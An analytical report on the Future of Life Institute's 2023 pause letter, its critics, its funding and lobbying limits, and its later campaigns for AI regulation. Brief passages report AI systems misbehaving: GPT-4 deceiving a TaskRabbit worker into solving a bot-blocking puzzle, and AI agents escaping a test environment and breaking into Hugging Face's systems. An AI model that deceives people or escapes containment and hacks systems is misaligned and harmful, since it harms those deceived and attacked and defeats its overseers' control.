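Leaders of these companies had said publicly that advanced AI was dangerous. FLI believed that they would welcome a pause, but that each feared falling behind the others by slowing down alone. A joint public commitment would remove that fear. The argument holds even if extinction is unlikely, provided that developers cannot reliably predict or control what they are building, that competition makes them less careful than they would like to be, and that a short delay does little harm compared with a serious accident.

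The disruption from a pause did look small in 2023, since only a few companies could train such a model and the public would have kept everything already on the market. FLI also had a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar. The field flourished afterward. But those biologists were mostly academics who were not racing to sell a product, so it was much easier for them to stop.

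### Objections

Some of the angriest critics were researchers whose work FLI had cited. The first item in its list of evidence was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major on the harms of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) supported the call for watermarks but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. They worried about companies that exploited workers, took data without permission, flooded the internet with synthetic media and concentrated power. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from the builders to the machines. They wanted laws forcing companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

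FLI replied, much as its staff did in Brussels, that it cared about present harms too, and pointed to its support for US action against misleading claims about AI. Gebru and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since FLI had asked for liability and audits and had raised propaganda and job losses. But they were right about the emphasis, because FLI made no request about the people who filter disturbing material for AI companies or the artists whose work the companies had used. A halt to training larger models would not have affected the models already on sale.

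Other sceptics doubted that AI was on its way to matching human abilities. FLI conceded that they might be right, but it saw no natural barrier to AI reaching that level and thought the consequences would be too large to ignore if it did. It also gave examples of existing dangers. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons, and in a test GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. These early signs were not proof, but they look more significant since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

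Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best argument against the letter's timing, though only in hindsight. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying them to learn how to control later systems, he argued, would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology.

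Amodei had a stake in the question, since Anthropic would have been one of the companies asked to stop. His argument is still persuasive about technical research but weaker about law, because legislators need years to write rules however capable current models are. FLI admitted its governance proposals would take longer than six months and hoped the pause would build political will for them.

The business writer Josh Bernoff called the letter "purely symbolic". He doubted that China, Russia or Saudi Arabia would ever pause, and predicted no action until AI caused a disaster. FLI answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That was plausible in 2023, but the same pause would cut far more into the US lead today. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that US companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so six months would use up at least half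 of that lead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought FLI was asking for too little. He refused to sign and wrote in Time magazine that large training runs should be halted worldwide and indefinitely. His colleague Nate Soares, who ran the institute, signed anyway. A later proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, avoided the dispute over length by tying pauses to tests for dangerous abilities instead of a set length of time. It cited a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. FLI's fixed period was simpler to explain, but it gave developers no way to show that they were ready to resume.

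### Was Musk trying to slow a rival?

In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis complained that the request mainly affected OpenAI and gave other companies time to catch up, including some where signatories worked. Musk was the most obvious target of this suspicion because he had co-founded OpenAI, left on bad terms in 2018, and incorporated a competitor, xAI, on 9 March 2023, less than two weeks before the date on the letter. He announced the company in July, before the six-month pause would have ended.

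A pause would have suited xAI, since a new company would have lost nothing by staying below GPT-4's level for six months. This explains at most why Musk signed the letter. He did not write it, and neither Bengio nor Russell, who also signed, was starting a competitor to OpenAI.

The press also emphasized Musk's money. Reuters called his foundation a major donor to FLI, and PC Gamer reported that its gift of about $4.2 million in 2021 was the largest on FLI's list. Both descriptions had a basis in public records, but they badly misled readers about who had funded FLI. Buterin's gift that year was about 160 times as large, and few people outside FLI knew its size. In 2022 FLI received less than $22,000 from all its donors combined, so by the time of the letter it did not depend on Musk.

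### Did the letter widen the debate?

No company announced a pause during the six months. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as agreement with FLI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities" in FLI's press release for the September deadline, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). He wrote that no new laws had passed and that no big company had promised to be open about its training data.

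FLI nevertheless credited the letter with starting "the global conversation about AI risk", citing a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing that Americans were worried and wanted AI to slow down. These all came after the letter, but politicians had good reason to take an interest in AI that spring even without it. ChatGPT was four months old when FLI published the letter, and GPT-4 had come out eight days before the letter's date.

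The polls are the weakest evidence. FLI cited surveys from August and September 2023 without comparing them with any from before March, so they don't show whether the letter caused the worry they recorded. FLI also mentioned that, in the same week as the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The center must have begun preparing its case earlier, and its president signed FLI's letter, so the two efforts probably had a common cause.

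Documents that mention the letter are more convincing evidence of its influence. FLI reported that within days UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press governments to adopt UNESCO's principles on AI ethics. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded with an open letter. They thought some of FLI's language was alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they called for a global summit on very powerful AI. Britain held such a summit at Bletchley Park in November. The demand for a summit reached legislators partly through FLI's letter, though it would be too much to say that FLI caused the summit.

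On 30 May, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The heads of the laboratories could sign it because it committed them to nothing. FLI may have made signing easier for them by taking the more radical position first, but there is little evidence either way, and Hinton was already growing more alarmed by the models themselves.

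The letter most likely sped up a debate that was coming anyway and made slowing down a respectable topic. Tallinn described FLI's aim similarly in September, saying the signatories had wanted to show the world how many experts were afraid and see how people responded. He found the results "mindblowing".

### What did Buterin's money contribute?

The Shiba Inu donation probably contributed little to the letter itself. FLI gives no cost for the letter in its FAQ or the September press release, but an open letter mostly takes staff time, a website and contacts, all of which FLI had before 2021. Its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons drew over two-thirds as many signatures as the pause letter, when FLI's budget was far smaller.

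Without Buterin's donation, FLI would still have had about $6.5 million from its savings at the start of 2021 and the Musk Foundation's gift. That would have lasted just over two years at its 2018 rate of spending and almost 14 years at its 2020 rate. A smaller FLI could therefore have written the same letter in March 2023, with the same advisers and many of the same signatories.

The gift is more likely to have helped with the follow-up than with the letter itself. By 2023 FLI had full-time policy staff, who published detailed recommendations within weeks of the letter and another set for the Bletchley summit. FLI's volunteers in 2015 would have struggled to do this while also lobbying in Brussels.

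### The laboratories change their minds

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's AI model Claude was by then writing more than 80% of its internal code, and the company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight. It suggested arms-control treaties as a loose model but gave few details. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think the call was genuine.

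A week after the Hugging Face break-in became public in July, employees of the leading AI laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one estimate he quoted, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

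The employees wanted to make a later pause possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". Mowshowitz thought the employees had gained support by talking about "pacing" and avoiding words like "pause" and "shutdown". Soares, who had signed FLI's letter, found the new one too soft about the danger. But the employees' main argument, that competition stops any company from slowing down alone, was the one FLI had made in 2023.

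*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Bernoff's prediction was nearly right. These incidents were not disasters, but they led to the first such pauses since FLI's letter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also urged the laboratories to slow down together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website.

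On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all publicly supported him within nine hours. Of the four, only Musk had signed FLI's letter. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face agents had shown what a more capable group might do. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

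Critics again suspected a commercial motive. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

Anthropic partly took up the challenge in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its models from theft and to align the next one better, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the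 decision. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

| | Who would slow down | What would change | For how long | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, March 2023 | All laboratories | No training above GPT-4's level | At least six months | Not specified |
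| Employees, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Governments and companies would prepare ways to slow down | Not specified | Part of what they wanted developed |
| Amodei, September 2026 | All leading companies, then other countries if possible | Slower progress, with training continuing | Ideally an extra year or two | Evaluators inside each company |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | A later start for one model | At least six weeks | Possibly its embedded evaluators |

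Anthropic's delay is the only one of the four that took effect. It is much smaller than what FLI wanted and hard to verify from outside. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be able to answer this. FLI asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, so Amodei's plan improves on the letter in this respect.

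In 2026, Amodei linked to the letter as an early call for a slowdown, but only to explain why he had disagreed with it. He attributed his change of mind to developments that summer, so it would be wrong to treat the events of 2026 as a delayed success for FLI. FLI did anticipate the central problem, that companies which want to slow down need a way to do it together. By 2026, it was asking for much more than the letter had. In a 2025 statement, which the Center for AI Safety described as building on the pause letter, FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it.

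## How does the institute lobby in Washington and the US states?

FLI tries to influence US lawmakers through a small policy staff and hired lobbyists, and its lobbying spending is well under half the legal limit. Congress has not passed the licensing system FLI wanted for advanced AI, and California's governor vetoed the most ambitious state bill it supported. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. FLI had opposed the ban, but so had many groups with more political influence.

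### How much may a charity spend on lobbying?

A US charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its work, but the tax code does not define "substantial". Most public charities can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the expenditure test, which sets a dollar limit. According to the IRS page *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity using the test may spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Churches and private foundations cannot use the test.

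FLI does use it. Siviq's copy of FLI's tax return for 2024 includes figures for Part II-A of the lobbying schedule, and the IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) reserves that part for charities that have chosen the test. FLI's limit for 2023, when it spent $16.3 million, works out like this:

| FLI's spending in 2023 | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
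| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $14,817,712 | 5% | $740,886 |
| Total: $16,317,712 | | $965,886 |

The result exactly matches the limit in FLI's return. A charity reaches the $1 million maximum when it spends $17 million, because the first $1.5 million of spending allows $225,000 of lobbying and 5% of the other $15.5 million allows $775,000. FLI passed that point in 2024, when it spent $17.4 million. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, but its limit was still $1 million.

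Buterin's gift therefore raised FLI's annual lobbying limit under this test, from $93,762 at its 2020 level of spending to $953,289 a year later. The limit stops rising once a charity spends $17 million a year, though the charity can still spend more on grants and advertising.

The limit covers both direct lobbying, which urges legislators to act on specific legislation, and grassroots lobbying, which urges the public to press legislators to do so. Grassroots lobbying may account for no more than a quarter of the limit (Political Law Briefing, 2026), so FLI can spend up to $250,000 on it.

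An advertisement normally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a side and encourages people to act. A general warning about AI does not count. FLI reported no grassroots lobbying in 2024, although it spent $1.9 million on advertising. The same distinction probably explains how it could plan an $8 million advertising campaign in 2026.

The penalties for lobbying too much are fairly mild. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, so FLI would owe $100,000 if it spent $1.4 million on lobbying in a year. It would risk its tax-exempt status only if its total lobbying spending over four years exceeded its combined limits for those years by more than 50%. For 2021 to 2024 that threshold was $5.9 million, and FLI reported spending $1.2 million.

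### What has FLI spent?

FLI reported $89,004 of lobbying on its tax return for 2021 and $293,683 for 2022. The table compares its later returns with the quarterly reports that federal lobbyists must file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Congress.wiki, a website that compiles these reports, lists a total of about $450,000 from the law firm Dentons US through March 2026. Of this, $360,000 was for 2025, which leaves about $90,000 for the first quarter of 2026.

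| Period | Lobbying on FLI's tax return | Share of its legal limit | Federal lobbying reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $377,752 | 39% | $180,000 |
| 2024 | $401,201 | 40% | $310,000 |
| 2025 | – | – | $360,000 |
| January to March 2026 | – | – | About $90,000 |

The tax returns and the federal reports differ because tax law and lobbying disclosure law define lobbying differently. The tax definition is limited to attempts to influence legislation, but it covers state legislatures as well as Congress and includes FLI's own staff time. The federal reports leave out state lobbying but include contacts with senior executive branch officials, even when no bill is involved.

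The reporting rules add to the difference. On the standard form, the *Lobbying Report* (2026), an outside firm estimates its income from a client to the nearest $10,000. An organisation with its own registered lobbyists reports its expenses instead. It can choose among three accounting methods, one of which uses the tax definition of lobbying for charities.

FLI's 2024 return lists $277,827 in lobbying fees, so the other $123,374 of its lobbying spending probably went mainly on staff time. FLI paid Dentons $439,130 that year for "strategic and lobbying consulting", more than twice the $201,122 that Siviq's *Dentons US LLP* lists for 2023. The 2024 payment exceeds FLI's lobbying fees, so a good part of the firm's work that year must have been advice that did not count as lobbying under tax law.

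FLI spends more to influence policy than any of these figures includes. Its programme of policy research, outreach and advocacy cost $3.0 million in 2024, more than seven times its reported lobbying spending. FLI declared roughly $480,000 for EU advocacy that year, but on its US tax return it classed at most $36,665 of that as lobbying. By then, much of its work in Brussels concerned how to apply the AI Act, and US tax law would not treat that work as lobbying on legislation.

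FLI's largest contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, a French company that received $1.45 million for research on securing AI computing hardware. FLI and Mithril had built a prototype for checking where an AI model came from and whether anyone had tampered with it. Regulators would need tools like this to enforce the rules FLI wants, so the contract may have advanced FLI's policy goals as much as its lobbying did.

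### Who does the lobbying?

The bills listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* suggest that FLI's early federal lobbying had modest aims. Most dealt with science funding and competition with China, and one became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Several would have funded the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was then writing voluntary guidance on AI risks.

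Dentons later registered to lobby for FLI on AI policy in general. Its team included Callie Fuselier, who had worked for two Democratic senators, and Matthew Cutts, according to ProPublica. In February 2026 another firm, BG Advocacy of Los Angeles, registered to lobby for FLI, so FLI's federal lobbying for the year may be higher than the first quarter suggests.

FLI is also tied to Future of Life Action and Research, which has Aguirre on its board. The name suggests that it may be a 501(c)(4), a type of sister organisation that charities often create because it can lobby without a dollar limit and take some part in elections. FLI's accounts for 2025 describe neither its tax status nor its work. It was probably doing very little, since it owed FLI only $2,883 in shared costs at the end of the year, while the Future of Life Foundation owed $959,308.

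### Licensing and the Senate

FLI wanted the developers of the most advanced AI to need a government licence. A company would have had to satisfy a regulator that a powerful model was safe before going ahead with it, much as a drug company must before selling a new medicine. The independent checks that FLI failed to get into the EU's AI Act would have become a condition of doing business.

FLI's best chance to make this case to senators came in October 2023, when Tegmark took part in one of the closed forums on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was holding. In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap based on the forums. The senators called for $32 billion a year for AI research and development, and left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees. FLI then wrote a policy paper on how to implement the roadmap, *Turning Vision into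 Action*, which it lists on its *Our mission* page. Congress passed no licensing law, and FLI gained little from the forum beyond access to senators.

FLI changed its pitch after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to its *Our work* page, its proposal for his AI Action Plan aimed to "protect the presidency from AI loss-of-control". This was a clever way to present an old concern to a president who disliked regulation. In the final plan, published that July, the administration supported research on controlling AI systems, but it also promised to remove regulations and encouraged open-source models. FLI lost on the main question of whether the government should restrict the most powerful models.

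### California and the fight over state laws

The states were more receptive. In 2024 FLI supported SB 1047, a bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster.

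The bill passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that it covered models based only on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill. Encode, the youth organisation that received $250,000 from FLI that year, was one of the bill's official sponsors. There is no evidence that Encode used FLI's money for the bill, but a funder can strengthen a campaign through such grants without reporting any lobbying of its own.

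SB 1047 still influenced later laws. In 2025 California passed a narrower bill by Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI measures that year, and other states, including New York, enacted transparency rules, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). These laws require much less than FLI wanted, but they are the main binding safety rules that US legislators have passed for advanced models.

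Many AI companies would prefer a single federal law that overrides the states' rules. They argue that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and would slow American companies down. FLI and other opponents reply that Congress has not passed strong rules, so an override now would leave little regulation in place. Both points are reasonable, and a strict federal law could satisfy both sides. The dispute is mainly about whether to give up the state laws before such a law exists.

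In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. FLI had campaigned against the ban, but so had 40 state attorneys general from both parties, several Republican governors and many child-safety groups. Given the margin, the result would very probably have been the same without FLI.

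Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House later sent Congress a four-page list of priorities for a federal law. In April 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* still described getting rid of the state laws as "a distant goal". FLI has looked for Republican allies on the issue, and in March 2026 it began a partnership in Florida, where Governor Ron DeSantis had publicly opposed a federal override.

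### The federal bills of late 2026

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month, senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

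Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, compared the three major proposals on advanced AI in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to FLI's old request because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. It is still a discussion draft, and it is the only proposal Transformer describes as having a Republican backer.

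None of the three was law in early December, but they show that ideas FLI had promoted since 2023 had moved from open letters into draft legislation. It is hard to say how much FLI contributed to this, because by then the heads of several leading laboratories were also calling for slower progress, and the break-in at Hugging Face had given legislators a much more concrete reason to act than any think tank could.

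### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Melanie Mitchell's objection that strict rules could shield the biggest companies from competition applies to both licensing and limits on open models. Lawyers, tests and delays make a licence expensive, and a company like Google can afford one much more easily than a start-up can. Developers of open models also cannot monitor or recall copies once they publish them, so they could not meet a condition that they stay in control of their models. If regulators insisted on that condition, small companies would have to rent models from a few large ones.

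The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested licensing to a Senate committee in May 2023. But the objection depends largely on which models need a licence. A rule limited to models that cost more than $100 million to train, as in SB 1047, would spare nearly every start-up the direct costs. The big companies' opposition to SB 1047 also makes it less likely that they thought strict rules would benefit them, though a company can want a licence and still object to being sued. The concern about open models is harder to answer, because a high threshold would still cover the best of them, and many small companies build on those.

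FLI replied that the industry spends far more on lobbying than FLI does. That is true, but it does not answer Mitchell's objection, because a small lobby can still promote a rule that helps large companies, whatever its motives. The reply is a better answer to the separate complaint that FLI has too much influence.

According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026), Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025. That is about 360 times what FLI's lobbyists reported, although the total includes clients outside the AI industry. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying, about 18 times as much as FLI.

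### Money for elections

Charities like FLI may not campaign in elections, but some other tax-exempt organisations may, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money for or against candidates if it does not coordinate with them, and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit can do some election work without naming its donors.

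Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The best-funded group on the other side is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards and has allied PACs in both parties.

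| Organisation | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Federal lobbying in 2025 | $360,000 |
| Leading the Future | Elections | More than $100 million committed at launch |
| Meta's super PACs | Elections | $65 million planned by February 2026 |
| Public First Action | Elections and advocacy | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 |

Among the groups that spend on elections, Leading the Future and Meta together had about twice as much money as Public First Action, which was catching up. Public First Action had raised $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the industry's spending. Leading the Future's launch commitments were nearly 280 times what FLI spent on federal lobbying in 2025, but this is a poor comparison because the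 money was for different purposes.

Anthropic, an AI company, gave Public First Action $20 million, up to a quarter of what the group had raised by June. That made it one of the main funders of the campaign for regulation, which complicates FLI's picture of a single industry on the other side. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, as many of its staff evidently do, but its donation is a better example of Mitchell's concern than FLI ever was.

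### Who won the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, treated the results as a victory for his side. In *The pro-human movement is winning*, Kleinman (2026) wrote that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had "embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI" and rejected some who took money from Silicon Valley. He named no candidates and cited no polls or vote counts.

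Outside observers agreed that AI had become a more important political issue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), noted that candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) was more cautious, judging that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It did find that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. Transformer is not entirely independent of FLI, which gave its publisher, the journalism organisation Tarbell, $150,000 in 2024. Any bias would probably favour FLI, which makes Transformer's doubts about FLI's interpretation more convincing.

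Kleinman was right about which side's groups did better, but he had little basis for saying why. When one party wins by wide margins, many of its candidates win for reasons unrelated to AI. Sludge also found early in the campaign that most of Leading the Future's advertisements did not mention AI, including those against candidates such as Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. A voter who saw one of these advertisements and still voted for the candidate it attacked was not necessarily voting for AI regulation.

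The results matter more for what Congress may now do. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and FLI will still be able to spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying it.

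## What have the public campaigns of 2025 and 2026 done?

FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. With its 2023 pause letter, FLI tried to influence laboratories and governments by showing how many experts were worried. Its newer campaigns are aimed at voters, parents, churches and unions. They have won FLI an unusually broad set of allies and put politicians from opposite ends of American politics on one stage, but there is little evidence that they have changed many people's minds.

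### From op-eds to advertising

| Year | Marketing and communications | Payroll | Marketing as a share of spending other than grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $960,938 | $2,588,551 | 13% |
| 2024 | $1,861,938 | $3,563,277 | 18% |
| 2025 | $5,794,889 | $5,018,628 | 30% |

When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described its outreach in 2024, it listed op-eds, comments to the press, talks and podcasts. According to its audited accounts for that year, it spent almost twice as much on payroll as on marketing. In 2025, it spent more on marketing than on payroll. The full shift was probably larger, because some of FLI's 2025 grants also paid for journalism, film and online video.

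Other groups worried about AI were making the same change, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). For a decade their donors had mostly funded work meant to convince elite institutions, but now the groups were hiring online creators. The difference in audience size helps explain why. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. FLI started a "digital media accelerator" in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The accelerator's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

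The campaigners also had a problem with their message. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. FLI's advertisements are about jobs, children and relationships.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", according to the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which FLI's website now dates March 2026.

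The AI researchers who signed included Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who led the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed, as did evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the actor Stephen Fry. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters appears to show 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter received.

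Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition fairly, but the second goes well beyond a safety rule, because governments would have to keep blocking a system that scientists agreed was safe if the public still did not want it. There is a good democratic argument for giving the public that power.

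FLI did not explain who would judge whether either condition had been met. Researchers disagree so much about AI that a broad consensus could take decades, or never come. A developer may not know whether a model will outperform all humans at most tasks until after training it, so a law would need a measurable proxy for superintelligence, such as computing power or test results. The pause letter had a similar gap, although GPT-4 gave people a fixed point of comparison.

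### Protect What's Human

FLI launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human on 9 February 2026. It planned to spend up to $8 million on the campaign, well above its entire 2025 marketing budget. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and FLI would initially spend a six- or seven-figure sum in each state, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). FLI timed the campaign this way partly because several of these states were considering AI laws, and partly because the industry's political groups were already spending heavily on the midterms.

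Combs describes two of the advertisements, each a minute long, in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines cannot raise children. In the other, the narrator talks about the hands that built America and says that "the most important intelligence is human". The second advertisement ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI." As he describes them, neither advertisement mentions extinction or superintelligence.

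Megan Garcia endorsed the campaign and played a prominent part in it. She had sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot, and the parties later settled. Her case is about a product people were already using, so a viewer can take it seriously without believing anything about future AI.

FLI does not seem to have published any measure of the advertisements' effect. It could have surveyed people before and after the campaign, both in the five states and in similar states where it did not advertise. The surveys would probably have found little change in support for regulation, since FLI said at the launch that large majorities in all five states already favoured regulating AI. The campaign could more plausibly have made people care about the issue when they voted, but the midterm results are too hard to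 interpret to show whether it did.

FLI's partnership with Florida, which began in March, covers training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This is more concrete than any known result of the advertisements, but Florida was not one of the five states, and there is no sign that the campaign led to the partnership.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI had meanwhile been recruiting organisations. In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a New Orleans hotel without knowing beforehand who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included union representatives and conservative academics. On 4 March, FLI released the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has 33 principles under five headings.

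| Heading | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | A prohibition on superintelligence with the same two conditions as before; an off-switch for powerful systems; no AI that copies or improves itself without human control |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies; no bailouts; democratic support for major changes to work and society |
| Protecting the human experience | Safety tests for chatbots before release; labels on AI-generated content; no exploiting children's emotional attachment |
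| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Legal liability for developers; prison or other criminal penalties for executives responsible for the worst harms |

The declaration gives much more space to present harms than the pause letter did. A large part of it covers child safety, addiction, labelling and liability. The signatories include Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

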